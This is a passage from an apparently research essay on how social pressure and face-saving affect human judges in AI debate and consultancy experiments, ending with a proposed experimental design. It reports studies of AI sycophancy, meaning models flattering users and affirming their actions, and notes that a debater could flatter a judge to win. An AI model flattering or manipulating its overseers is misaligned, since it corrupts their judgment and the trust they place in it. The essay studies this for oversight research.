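In the original experiment, with ten students per group, students gave the computer an average rating of 5.6 out of ten when they answered on that same computer and 4.5 when they answered on another one. Heyselaar's 132 participants averaged 5.7 in both conditions. The original difference was about 1.6 standard deviations, well above the average effect of Asch's unanimous majority. With groups that small, only a large difference could have been statistically significant. The replication's 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.37 to 0.31 standard deviations, which rules out an effect close to the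 original size but not a small one.

The original researchers explained their result with the Computers Are Social Actors (CASA) theory. It holds that people automatically apply social rules to anything that gives social cues, because human brains evolved when only living creatures gave them. If so, familiarity with computers should make no difference. Heyselaar suggests instead that the effect occurs only while a technology is new, and sorts earlier experiments by whether the technology was new at the time. For example, people responded socially to a voice-activated navigation system in 2005, but not to a text chatbot in 2003 or to robots in 2021.

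However, it is easier to call a technology old after learning that people were not polite to it. The first result may also have been due to chance, since the samples were small. Heyselaar notes that participants in 2022 may have assumed the two computers shared data through the cloud, and so been polite on both.

Researchers disagree about whether people will treat chatbots socially. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* predicts that they still will, because chatbots are a newer technology and give richer cues than a desktop computer. *One size fits all?* found that people were less considerate towards robots than towards other people, even after the researchers adapted the task to suit robots. But *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (2025) cites an experiment in which people used face-saving moves with robots too.

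These results could all hold if people soften how they disagree with a machine without changing what they decide. Politeness theory allows for this because it mostly concerns wording. But no one in these experiments was asked to rule against a machine that had argued for an answer.

### Who people think is listening

People seem to care whether another person is watching them through the machine. In *It's Only a Computer*, Gratch, Lucas and colleagues (2014) recruited 239 people for a health interview with a virtual woman on a screen. The researchers told some participants that a computer program controlled her, and others that a colleague in another room could see and hear them and was choosing her replies. They separately varied whether a person or a program really controlled her, so they could distinguish the effect of the belief from the effect of the conversation.

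Participants who believed they were talking to a program reported less fear of negative evaluation (a total score of 16.5 against 18.6). They also scored lower on impression management, the effort to appear in a good light (56.3 against 59.8). Who actually controlled the virtual woman did not significantly affect either score. One participant complained about the people in the other room: "I would have said a lot more stuff if they weren't there."

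The evidence is only moderately strong. The difference in impression management was borderline statistically significant. After random assignment, the researchers dropped more than a third of the participants, including those who misidentified who was in control, which could have made the two groups differ. Both scores also came from questionnaires. According to the University of Southern California, research led by Lucas found that people were more honest about their symptoms when they believed no human was listening.

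A patient who hides a symptom and a judge who hides an opinion are both trying to control how others see them, though a symptom is far more private than a view about a clinical trial. If the finding carries over, a judge will worry less about what the AI debater thinks of them than about what the manager reading along thinks.

The relief may not last. Gratch and colleagues mention a study in which patients who talked to a virtual human became more concerned with making a good impression over time, while those who used a text-based system became less concerned. A judge who talks to the same AI debater by voice for months might therefore start to treat it more like a person.

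### Embarrassment, attachment and being corrected

Recent studies also find that people are less afraid of being judged when they talk to a chatbot. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), participants reported more comfort and willingness to share their feelings with an AI than with a human partner, by 0.36 standard deviations. The 1,279 people who chose to share with the AI rated it as far less judgmental than a human, but those who chose a human saw the two as equally non-judgmental. A company that asks for volunteers to judge AI systems may mostly attract people like those who chose the AI.

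This could improve judging by making it easier for judges to ask naive questions they might not ask a human expert, at least if colleagues can't read the questions.

Attachment works in the other direction. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), which analyses accounts of teenagers' use of companion chatbots, finds that the absence of a physically present person reduced the immediate fear of embarrassment. But some users felt guilty about leaving the chatbot, and one felt that an offline relationship might be a betrayal. A contract worker who reads one transcript has no such bond, but someone who has confided in an assistant every day for a year might find it hard to rule against it in a debate with a rival.

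People can also feel hurt when a machine contradicts them. *Polite But Boring?* (2026) compared ways for a chatbot to give feedback. One participant "felt offended and kinda upset like I was being shamed" when the chatbot challenged them. Others called its tone rude, and some began to doubt its competence. An AI debater that bluntly corrects a judge's misreading could therefore lose credibility even when the correction is right. Softer wording may not always help, because some participants disliked the chatbot's attempts to sound human and wanted plain facts.

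So a judge can have face to protect even if the debater has none, and a debater trying to win has a reason to protect the judge's face.

### When the machine protects the user's face

*Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) defines social sycophancy as the excessive preservation of a user's face. In one example, a user asks whether it was wrong to leave bags of rubbish hanging on a tree in a park with no bins. The human reply is yes, because the park expects visitors to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, answers no and calls the user's intention to clean up "commendable".

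Most earlier research measured whether a model agrees with a false statement such as "Nice is the capital of France". That approach doesn't work for personal advice, where there is often no agreed right answer. Cheng and colleagues therefore compared replies from eight models with human replies to 3,027 open-ended requests for advice, and used GPT-4o to label four behaviours:

| Behaviour | AI replies | Human replies |
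|---|---|---|
| Reassures the user without criticism | 76% | 22% |
| Hedges or words advice indirectly | 87% | 20% |
| Suggests only coping or reflection | 53% | 17% |
| Accepts the assumptions in the question | 90% | 60% |

The average difference is 47 percentage points. Three human annotators checked a sample of the labels, and GPT-4o agreed with their majority view at least 83% of the time.

Cheng and colleagues count reassurance as protecting positive face and the other three behaviours as protecting negative face. Brown and Levinson treat contradiction as a threat to positive face, so they would classify some of these behaviours differently. The classification doesn't affect the percentages, but it makes them a poor test of which kind of face matters more.

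A fifth measure used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Among posts where the top comment blamed the user, the models cleared the user in 42% of cases, with individual models ranging from 18% to 65%. Reddit's top comments are a debatable standard, because readers may reward bluntness. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) describes a later measure that depends less on this standard. It measures moral sycophancy, which means taking the user's side in a moral conflict whatever that side is. If a model tells each person in a quarrel that they alone were right, it is wrong at least once, whoever deserves the blame.

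*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 11 models tested affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. This figure is best read as a gap in percentage points, because it is the average of the figures for the three datasets (48, 51 and 47), and a relative increase can't be calculated for the Reddit cases, where the human rate was 0%.

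They then measured how such replies affect people. In two experiments, participants imagined themselves in a conflict where Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their behaviour. In a third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with an AI over eight turns. The figures show how much higher or lower ratings were, on seven-point scales, in the group that received approval.

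| | Imagined conflict, tone varied | Imagined conflict, source varied | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Belief in being right | +2.04 | +1.53 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −1.03 | −0.49 |

Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the conflict, and 50% of those who had received the AI's approval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had not. Approval raised ratings of the quality of the AI's reply by 9% to 15%. In the first and third experiments, it also raised trust in the AI by 6% to 9% and the stated likelihood of using it again by 13%. An earlier version of the paper, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), reports that participants praised the approving AI's objectivity about as often as the disapproving one's.

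The experiments had no neutral condition. Cheng and colleagues explain that participants often took supposedly neutral replies as approval. The results therefore show the difference between approval and disapproval. The disapproving AI in the third experiment had instructions to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so some of the difference may come from criticism making people more willing to apologise.

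A judge who has already declared a view resembles these participants, because a machine's approval could make it harder to take back an early mistake. In a consultancy where the AI may choose its answer, it can adopt the judge's opinion. A debater defending the opposite answer has to disagree, but it can still flatter the judge, perhaps by calling the judge's first reading perceptive before arguing against it. Its opponent can point out the flattery. When a judge posts a probability after each round, as in Michael and colleagues' experiments, the debater who is ahead can also praise the judge's good sense. Hiding the estimates from the debaters would remove that opportunity.

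### Moral advice under an AI label

If people protect the face of whoever advises them, the same advice should influence them more when they think a person wrote it. Cheng and colleagues tested this in their second experiment. An AI wrote all the replies, but the researchers told some participants that another person had written theirs. The label had no significant effect on how right participants felt they were or how willing they were to repair the relationship.

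Participants rated the supposed human adviser higher than the AI for moral trust (by 1.09 points), capability (0.56) and the quality of the reply (0.64), but they followed the verdicts of both to a similar degree. Cheng and colleagues cite other research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

Judges who say they distrust AI debaters may therefore still be influenced by them. The experiment is weaker evidence about face, because neither the supposedly human adviser nor the AI would find out whether the participant agreed. To test whether participants agree with a human adviser out of politeness, researchers would have to tell them that the adviser will see their answer.

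### Teachers and harsh marks

Experts sometimes do treat the same judgment differently when they think an AI made it. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, asked 1,339 Greek teachers to review a mark of 5 out of 10. A checklist showed which of the pupil's five answers were correct. In the harsh version four were correct, so the fair mark was 8, and in the lenient version only one was correct, so the fair mark was 2. The researchers randomly told teachers that the 5 came from a colleague or from an AI system. They then measured how far each teacher's own mark was from the fair one:

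| Suggested mark | From a colleague | From an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 1.38 points | 1.58 points |
| Too lenient | 1.93 points | 1.81 points |

When the mark was three points too harsh, teachers corrected a little more than half of the error if they thought a colleague had made it, and a little less than half if they thought an AI had. After adjustment for the teachers' backgrounds, subjects and counties, the difference was 0.30 points (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50), or 22% of the error they left uncorrected when they thought a colleague had made it. Without adjustment, the difference was 0.20 points, or about 14%.

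The label made no significant difference to lenient marks, but the confidence interval (−0.63 to 0.41) is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. A further test that combined both versions found that the label's effect depended on whether the mark was harsh or lenient.

Teachers were more willing to correct a harsh colleague than a harsh AI. Politeness would lead us to expect the opposite, because overruling a colleague threatens the colleague's face. But the colleague was imaginary and would never have heard about the correction, so politeness had little chance to affect the result. The experiment still shows that judges can defer to a machine without wanting to be kind to it.

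Goulas and colleagues attribute the deference mainly to the AI's perceived ability, which they estimate accounts for 73% of the effect, and to its perceived responsibility for the mark, which they estimate accounts for 47%. The shares add up to more than 100% because the researchers estimated them separately and the two perceptions overlap. Teachers reported these perceptions after giving their marks, so they may have been justifying a decision they had already made. Teachers also rated the human grader's ability higher than the AI's in both versions, which fits poorly with this explanation.

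The effect was clearest among younger teachers, those with postgraduate degrees and those confident with technology, although the differences between groups were uncertain. If this pattern holds, hiring people who are comfortable with AI would not by itself produce judges who are better at overruling it. AI debate has a safeguard that the teachers lacked. The opposing debater can point out that four of the five answers were correct, so a judge would have to ignore that argument as well as the checklist to make the same mistake.

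### Answering for a decision made with a machine

In 2000, the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested whether accountability makes people check automated aids more carefully. People who rely on an automated aid may miss a problem because the aid gave no alert, or follow its instruction even though more reliable information contradicts it. Participants who had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer of these errors.

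The automated aid had no face to protect, so the improvement came from expecting to answer to a person. But Lerner and Tetlock found that accountability helps most when people don't know what the audience thinks. A judge whose employer has just bought one of the AI debaters may think they know their employer's view. Overruling that debater could look like criticism of the purchase, and following it gives the judge an excuse if the verdict turns out wrong.

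People can rely too little on a machine and also check it too little. In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026, *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*) found that people gave an AI's predictions less weight than they deserved, but put in less effort when the AI was confident. The researchers attribute much of the underweighting to people's overconfidence in their own information. A judge could similarly skim a confident debater's argument and still feel independent of it.

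Warnings may help people notice errors. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, people classified samples with the help of an AI that was sometimes wrong. Of those who were warned, 93% later said they had detected errors, compared with 81.6% of the others. But these are reports from memory, and a warning may make people more likely to say they saw errors. Among people who reported errors, the two groups' estimates of how often the AI was wrong did not differ significantly.

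Researchers studying AI debate would want to know whether accountability changes judges' verdicts or only how carefully judges say they checked. *AI adoption by human experts* (Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich, 2026) uses a design that could separate the two. In the study, 372 Danish doctors made decisions about urinary infections before and after receiving a test result, which some saw as an AI prediction and others as an ordinary dipstick test of the same accuracy. Recording a judge's verdict before and after a debate would show what the debate changed, and researchers could then vary who reviews the verdict.

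### More information instead of better manners

A simpler explanation for the influence of AI systems is that they make many claims. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models in three experiments with 76,977 participants and 707 political issues, and checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims. Training and prompting made the models more persuasive largely by getting them to give more information. LSE's summary of the results, *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* (2025), reports that information-dense arguments were the most convincing, and that the most persuasive arguments tended to be the least accurate.

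This can explain several findings without appealing to face. Liu and colleagues shifted verdicts by adding padding and jargon, which may have made one side look better informed. In Cheng and colleagues' first experiment, the content of the reply had a large effect on how right participants felt, but a warm, human-like tone had no significant effect. If people respond to content, the same advice should also influence them about equally whether it is labelled as human or AI, and it did.

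An approving reply such as "You were not in the wrong" is both a claim about a quarrel and a compliment, so an experiment that compares approval with disapproval can't separate the effects of the two. Hackenburg and colleagues studied political opinions, where most people have no personal conduct to defend. Their results are a better guide to a judge reading a debate about tax policy than to a judge whose earlier verdict is being challenged.

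Information and face can both affect verdicts, and observing some of the judges offers a way to separate the two effects. If only information matters, a densely argued case should gain as many verdicts from judges who decide in private as from judges whose manager is watching. If face matters too, the gain should depend on which answer the manager seems to prefer. An experiment could vary both the density of one debater's case and whether the judge is observed. Detecting a difference of 8.6 percentage points between the two gains would take about 4,200 judges, four times as many as a simple comparison of observed and private judging, because the researchers would be estimating a difference between two differences.

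### The people behind the machine

Heyselaar's result suggests that an AI debater adds little to concerns about face when a judge gives a verdict. These concerns may be somewhat stronger for someone who has grown attached to the system or is talking to it live, but the evidence on attachment comes from companion chatbots that nobody was asked to judge.

Anyone who can see the verdict, such as an employer or colleague, remains an audience for the judge even when the debaters are machines. Gratch and colleagues' results suggest that believing someone is listening through the machine can produce audience effects, even if nobody is. The judge's self-image also matters in private, because a correction can hurt even when no one else reads it.

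Unlike human debaters, AI debaters have developers, who may observe the judging. A judge at an AI company might have to choose between the company's new model and an older one. The team that spent months on the new model may read the transcript, and the judge may know them socially. The judge could then feel pressure to favor the new model, even though neither model will be offended. An audience experiment could measure this pressure by having one debater's developers observe the judge.

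## AI debate experiments with a single human judge

Researchers who test AI debate on people mainly want to know whether it leads judges to the right answer. They have not set out to study pressure from onlookers. But they do choose who judges, who argues, whether the judge can ask questions and what the judge is paid for, and those choices affect how much face a judge could gain or lose.

### Debates about a story the judge hasn't read

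In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues tested debates between people on QuALITY, a set of hard multiple-choice questions about long texts. The debates lasted one or two turns. Carro and colleagues, reviewing this work, report that such short debates did not make judges more accurate.

Michael and colleagues used questions from the same set but let the debates run longer. The debaters could read the whole science fiction story behind each question, while the judge saw only their arguments and the short passages they quoted. After each round, the judge decided whether to continue. People argued in some of the 413 sessions, and GPT-4 argued in others.

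| Who argued | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people (debate) | 154 | 84% | 2.7 |
| One person (consultancy) | 96 | 74% | 4.0 |
| Two AIs (debate) | 87 | 78% | 3.8 |
| One AI (consultancy) | 76 | 80% | 4.2 |

When people argued, debate's advantage over consultancy was statistically significant (*p* = 0.04). When GPT-4 argued, the difference was not significant, partly because GPT-4 was bad at defending wrong answers. It misled the judge in only 13% of the consultancies where it argued for the wrong answer, compared with 40% for people.

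These judges were colleagues who also debated each other for months, so courtesy had more chance to affect their judging than in later experiments with AI debaters. It might have led them to stop too soon, because another round would have made two colleagues write another speech, which is an imposition in politeness theory. In a quarter of the human debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had stopped after one round, when another would have taken 0.05 points off the judge's score. Judges did end human debates about one round sooner than AI debates, but a better explanation is that the AI debates ran long because judges found it hard to get new quotations from GPT-4. Another round would have imposed on a human consultant too, yet consultancies lasted about as long with a person as with an AI.

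The group also developed its own norm that a debater caught in an obvious lie usually lost, although the researchers had asked judges only to work out which answer the question's author had marked as correct. The judges may have been punishing dishonesty, or they may have inferred that a liar was defending the wrong answer. That inference was sometimes wrong, because debaters with the right answer could misread the story, and at least one lied on purpose.

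Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used AI debaters and recruited judges through an annotation platform. To make the debaters more persuasive, they had each AI write 16 versions of an argument and used a model standing in for the judge to pick the most convincing one. Judges were right in 88% of debates and 78% of consultancies, compared with 60% when people saw only the question and the two answers. Debate had not beaten consultancy with GPT-4 a few months earlier, and better AI debaters may explain the difference.

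The researchers began with 30 judges and kept 21, based on how well they agreed with one another and explained their verdicts. They didn't use the correct answers to select judges, because nobody would have those answers in real use. The filter probably did little harm here, because the researchers had chosen questions that every careful reader of the story had answered correctly. On a question that most people get wrong, it could remove the best judges. A judge who knew about the filter would also have a reason to guess what the others would say.

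Khan and colleagues came close to varying the judge's social position by having the judge read a finished transcript in some debates and letting the judge question the debaters after each round in others. Accuracy was identical in the two formats. Asking questions lets a judge clear up doubts but can also reveal ignorance, so the benefit and the embarrassment may both have been negligible, or they may have cancelled out. The comparison can't show which, and it changed what the debaters wrote as well as what the judge did.

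They also read through all 161 wrong verdicts. In 14% of the wrong consultancy verdicts (about 14 cases, judging by the published percentages), the judge had gone along with the consultant although it offered no plausible evidence. This resembles politeness towards an AI, but the transcript would look the same if the judge simply trusted the consultant. Far more often, in 74% of the wrong consultancy verdicts, the judge could not get the consultant to reveal the evidence against its answer.

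### Judges with opinions of their own

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Salman Rahman and colleagues used claims about COVID-19 because people are more likely to have views about the pandemic than about an obscure science fiction story. They screened 650 people on Prolific and selected 68 judges, half with mainstream views of the pandemic and half with sceptical ones. Each judge marked a claim as true or false and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. The judge then spent three rounds questioning either two AI debaters or one AI consultant, gave a new verdict and confidence rating, and wrote a justification.

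Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% across 448 debates and went from 61.4% to 60.0% across 448 consultancies. Mainstream judges finished at 71% after debates and 56% after consultancies. Sceptical judges finished at 69% and 64%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Because each judge took part in many sessions, the 448 debates provide less information than verdicts from 448 different people would.

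Before the debates, the two camps were almost equally accurate, at 64% and 62%. A person's general view of the pandemic evidently had little to do with whether they were right about a specific claim, such as whether homemade cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones. A sceptic who changed their verdict on cloth masks was therefore hardly breaking with other sceptics, and had little face to lose with them.

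The consultancies show how readily judges gave up an answer they had already recorded:

| Consultant's answer | Judge's first answer | Sessions | Judge ended with the consultant's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | The same | 135 | 90% |
| Wrong | The same | 90 | 81% |
| Right | The opposite | 83 | 75% |
| Wrong | The opposite | 140 | 51% |

When the consultant disagreed with them, judges switched to its answer in 133 of 223 sessions (60%), although Rahman and colleagues write that disagreement frequently triggered resistance. People who cared a great deal about looking consistent would have switched less. Judges switched more often when the consultant was right, so they were not simply deferring to it, but they still abandoned a correct answer half the time when the consultant was wrong.

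Carro and colleagues chose subjects that few people feel strongly about, such as 3D-printed organs and mirror-image molecules. They first asked each judge a general question, such as whether there are supersonic aircraft that can fly reliably, and grouped the judges by whether this general belief was right. Each judge then answered a more specific question, took part in a single session and answered the specific question again.

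Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among the 92 judges who read a debate (*p* = .028, after correction for multiple tests) and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% among the 80 in consultancies. The debate result depends on 23 people who changed their answers, 19 to the right answer and 4 to the wrong one. More people changed their answers in consultancies, but 16 moved to the right answer and 18 to the wrong one. Average confidence rose by 16 points in consultancies, from 57 to 73, and by 10 points in debates.

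This is good evidence that debate corrected mistakes, but weaker evidence that it beat consultancy. The debate judges happened to start with lower accuracy, so they had more room to improve. Their final accuracy was 8.9 points higher than that of the consultancy judges, with a 95% confidence interval from about −6 to 24. When measured as change from starting accuracy, the difference was 18.8 points, with an interval from about 2 to 36 before any correction for multiple tests. The tasks also differed, since only consultancy judges could question the AI. Average pay was £11.48 an hour for consultancy and £16.93 for debate.

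A further 89 judges read a debate on one subtopic and then answered a question about a different one in the same field. They were right 58% of the time, compared with 51% on their first question, and the result did not differ significantly from chance. So it is unclear whether judges had revised their view of the field as a whole or only their answer to the question debated.

### An AI that is usually right

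Consultants in these experiments defended a wrong answer about half the time, but people who consult an AI generally expect it to be right. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested judges who knew that the AI was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". The AI was right on three out of four questions. The questions covered medicine, two areas of law and translation into Lojban, an invented language, so most judges could not rely on their own knowledge.

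In the first experiment, 192 people from Prolific answered four questions each, talked to the AI and then revised their answers. Half of them first read a very short debate with one AI-written argument for each answer. Those who read the debate reached 73% accuracy and the others 69%, while the AI alone scored 75%. The debate had no significant overall effect on how much accuracy improved.

However, the debate made judges less deferential. A judge who began undecided would on average have ended up 83% confident in the AI's answer without the debate and 74% confident with it. When the AI was wrong, judges who had read both arguments were more accurate, although the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance. An opposing debater may have given them support for disagreeing with the AI. A simpler explanation is that the second argument contained useful information.

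In the second experiment, which had no debate, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions over several weeks. They saw the AI's answer, researched it online for about 20 minutes and then gave a final probability. Half also received AI-written suggestions about what to look up, but these did not help. Accuracy was 73% with the suggestions and 74% without them. After their research, participants in both groups were more confident in the AI's answers, including the wrong ones.

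Average confidence rose across the questions where the AI was wrong, though careful weighing of evidence should have lowered it. A person who searches for a contradiction and finds none can reasonably become more confident, but the average rise means that people either interpreted what they found in the AI's favour or had initially trusted it less than its record deserved. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, the shorter published version, favour the first explanation, but add that the bias may be weaker under better methods of oversight or with expert judges.

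One participant who could not settle a legal question relied on the AI because it was usually right, writing, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". The AI's accuracy is a reason to treat its answer as evidence, and is unrelated to sparing anyone's feelings.

These freelancers were observed more closely than the judges in any of the other experiments. They recorded their screens while researching and submitted the videos, and a project manager or researcher had already assessed their work on a trial version of the task. Freelancers who wanted more work had a reason to look diligent. But all of them had to submit recordings, so it is impossible to tell whether being recorded changed their answers.

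Recchia and colleagues changed the incentives between two waves of freelancers. The first wave received $17.50 a question and could earn an extra $100 by explaining their answers. The second wave had to explain every answer and earned an extra $15 for each correct answer. Accuracy was 74% in both waves among people without the AI's suggestions, and rose from 72% to 75% among those with them. Paying for accuracy and requiring explanations made little visible difference, but the comparison is rough because the waves also had different instructions and different people.

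### The judges' social conditions

Things other than evidence can also sway judges. Liu and colleagues found that presentation alone moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points among 369 judges. The table compares the social conditions in which judges worked. It leaves out Parrish and colleagues' experiments, and a dash marks an omitted detail.

| Experiment | Who could identify the judge | Who argued | Could judges ask questions? | Did they explain their verdicts? | Did they learn the right answer? | Did accuracy earn money? |
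|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | Colleagues, once the debate was over | Colleagues or an AI | Yes | Comments each round | After every debate | No, but a leaderboard ranked them |
| Khan and colleagues | Researchers | AI | In some sessions | Yes | Only in training | – |
| Rahman and colleagues | Researchers, by platform account | AI | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| Recchia and colleagues, first experiment | Researchers, by platform account | AI | Yes | Notes on their reasoning | – | No, but good questioning could earn £6 |
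| Recchia and colleagues, second experiment | Researchers who had assessed earlier work | AI, one side only | No | Optional, later compulsory | – | In the second wave |
| Carro and colleagues | Researchers, by platform account | AI | Only in consultancy | No | One session each | No |
| Liu and colleagues | Researchers, by platform account | AI | No | Optional | Only in a practice round | $0.50 |

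None of these experiments varied whether anyone observed the judge. They varied the number of debaters, whether the judge could ask questions, the judge's earlier beliefs and the incentives, but within each experiment every judge had much the same audience. The table doesn't cover every debate experiment, so another may have tested this.

Comparing the rows can't replace that test, because any effect of the audience can't be separated from the other differences between the experiments. Khan and colleagues' judges, who received no feedback after training, were right in 88% of debates, while Michael and colleagues' judges, who had feedback and a leaderboard, were right in 84%. But the debaters differed as well. Carro and colleagues' judges scored far lower than both, but they judged questions that no text settled, and no platform checked the quotations.

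The conditions do show which social pressures the judges could have faced. In six of the seven rows, the judge never overruled a human debater. The remaining audience was a researcher who could see an account number and, on Prolific, approve or reject the work. Carro and colleagues reviewed every submission by hand before approving it, which gave participants a reason to look conscientious but no obvious reason to prefer one answer. These experiments are a reasonable guide to how well people judge debates when little is socially at stake, but they may overestimate accuracy for a judge whose manager prefers one side.

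### Why sticking to a belief is weak evidence of face saving

In Carro and colleagues' debate experiment, 45 judges held a wrong general belief. Of these, 36 answered the specific question wrongly at first, and 23 of those 36 still answered it wrongly after the debate. Several other explanations fit this result at least as well as a reluctance to admit mistakes, though Goffman's work and the experiments on public commitment make that reluctance plausible.

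A confident person should need strong evidence to change sides. Suppose a judge is 80% sure of A, which is odds of 4 to 1, and the debate contains evidence that favours B by 3 to 1. The judge's odds should fall to 4 to 3, or 57% for A. An ideally rational judge would therefore still choose A, which would look like stubbornness to anyone who saw the verdict but not the drop in reported confidence.

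Confirmation bias can also preserve a belief without any concern for appearances. A judge may read the favoured side's argument generously and look for holes in the other. Other judges may have skimmed the debate or failed to follow it. Some may have followed it and found the wrong side more convincing, since one debater was trying to persuade them of it.

People can also feel committed to an answer that no one else will ever see. Deutsch and Gerard's students resisted a false majority after writing their answers on a pad that they wiped clean and showed to nobody. This desire for consistency for its own sake is at most closely related to face saving.

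Face saving requires an audience. An anonymous participant's audience is the researcher, who receives both answers and could notice a reversal. The researcher is a weak audience, however, and a participant who is asked the same question before and after a debate may well guess that the researcher hopes for a change. Concern for appearances could therefore have increased the number of reversals as easily as reduced it.

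The reversals are therefore poor evidence that face doesn't matter. Judges changed 60% of their answers when a consultant disagreed, which shows only that recording an answer didn't strongly commit them to it under those conditions. To attribute stubbornness to face, researchers would have to show that judges stick to their first answers more when someone whose opinion they care about can see both the first and final answers.

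### The missing experiment

Such an experiment would need little new equipment. Carro and colleagues have generated 200 debates with known answers and published their data, and a pilot study could pick out the transcripts that divide judges most evenly. Concern for face should change verdicts most easily in those close debates. The procedure could run as follows:

1. Every judge reads the same finished transcript and learns that a named reviewer believes one of the answers. A coin toss decides whether the judge gets a reviewer who believes A or one who believes B.
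2. A second coin toss decides what the judge hears about privacy. Observed judges learn that the reviewer will see their name and verdict and may ask about it. Private judges learn that the reviewer will see only the totals.
3. The judge gives a verdict.
4. A separate team asks for the judge's opinion again, promises not to pass it on and pays a bonus if it is right.

Both groups have to hear the reviewer's opinion. If only the observed judges heard it, they might follow the reviewer because an informed person's view is evidence, and the researchers couldn't separate this informational influence from the wish to please. If the researchers used two real reviewers who disagree, they also wouldn't have to lie about what anyone thinks.

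The outcome is the proportion of judges who side with their reviewer. Because chance decides which answer the reviewer favours, private judges who ignore the reviewer will agree with them about 50% of the time, whichever answer is more convincing. If observed judges agree 58.6% of the time, being observed has raised agreement by 8.6 percentage points. The researchers can then check separately how being observed affected accuracy when the reviewer was right and when they were wrong.

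A judge who has just publicly declared A may repeat it in the confidential answer to stay consistent, which would make private belief look closer to the public verdict than it was. Judges also change their answers because of second thoughts, so the researchers need the private group's changes as a baseline. In an invented example, 5% of 523 observed judges have second thoughts in each direction, which is 26 people each way. If another 45 sided with the reviewer only for show and now admit it, 71 people will move away from the reviewer's answer and 26 towards it, an imbalance large enough to detect easily.

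#### How many judges it needs

The number of judges in each group follows from a standard formula for comparing two proportions:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here *p₁* and *p₂* are the rates at which private and observed judges agree with the reviewer. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With rates of 50% and 58.6%:

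n = 7.85 × (0.250 + 0.243) / 0.086² ≈ 523

The experiment therefore needs roughly 520 judges per condition (526 by a slightly stricter version of the formula), or about 1,050 in total. Liu and colleagues had just over a third of that number. If Carro and colleagues had observed half of their 92 debate judges, they could have reliably detected only a difference of about 27 points or more.

The 8.6-point benchmark comes from research on presentation, and an audience may have a larger or smaller effect. The benchmark's 95% confidence interval runs from 2.9 to 14.2 points. Detecting an effect at the top of that range would take about 190 judges per condition, and detecting one at the bottom would take about 4,660. The two peer review trials together suggest that signing makes a difference of 12 points. If being observed had as large an effect on judges, about 265 per condition would be enough.

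Researchers also have to recruit more people than they can use. Liu and colleagues excluded 31 of 400 participants, and Carro and colleagues kept 507 of about 690. At those rates, a study that needs 1,050 judges would have to recruit between 1,140 and 1,430 people. Paying each of them $4.50, as Liu and colleagues did, would cost between $5,100 and $6,400 before bonuses and platform fees.

Fewer judges would be needed if each ruled on several debates. If each judged eight, and verdicts from the same judge were only slightly correlated (0.05, say), about 90 judges per condition would be enough. Each judge would have to stay in one condition throughout, because someone who has expected a reviewer to read their verdict may still feel watched in later debates.

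Recruiting from Prolific would be cheap, but the experiment might miss the effect. Judges are unlikely to feel much embarrassment in front of a reviewer they will never meet again, so finding no difference would be weak evidence about people who work for the same manager every week. A company that already employs raters could run the same comparison with a real supervisor as the reviewer, provided it guaranteed that no verdict would affect anyone's pay or future work. That guarantee would remove part of the pressure being studied, so the result would probably understate the effect in ordinary work.

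## Panels of judges: discussion, open votes and secret votes

A company that uses AI debate could have several people judge each debate and go with the majority, so that the others can outvote one person's mistake. But if the judges meet or see one another's votes, each also has an audience of colleagues. So whether a panel does better than a single judge depends partly on who sees which votes, and when.

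### Why three judges can do better than one

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French philosopher and mathematician, worked out when a majority is more reliable than its members. Suppose three judges each have a probability *p* of being right, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are:

M = p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If three judges make independent mistakes and each is right 60% of the time, their majority vote is right 64.8% of the time (0.216 for all three being right plus 0.432 for exactly two). With seven such judges, this rises to 71.0%, and it approaches 100% as the panel grows. But if each judge is right only 45% of the time, a majority of three is right 42.5% of the time and a majority of seven 39.2%. Carro and colleagues' single judges were right 41.3% of the time before reading a debate and 57.6% afterwards. If their mistakes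 were independent, a majority vote would have been less accurate than a single judge before the debate and more accurate after it.

The gain disappears if the judges vote aloud and the two later judges always repeat the first one's vote. Every decision is then 3–0, and the panel is right 60% of the time, the same as one judge. The company pays three judges for one independent opinion, and the unanimous vote makes that opinion look more certain than it is.

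Copying only some of the time does nearly as much damage. If each later judge copies the first with probability *c* and otherwise votes independently, the panel's accuracy is

M = p + (1 − c)² · p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

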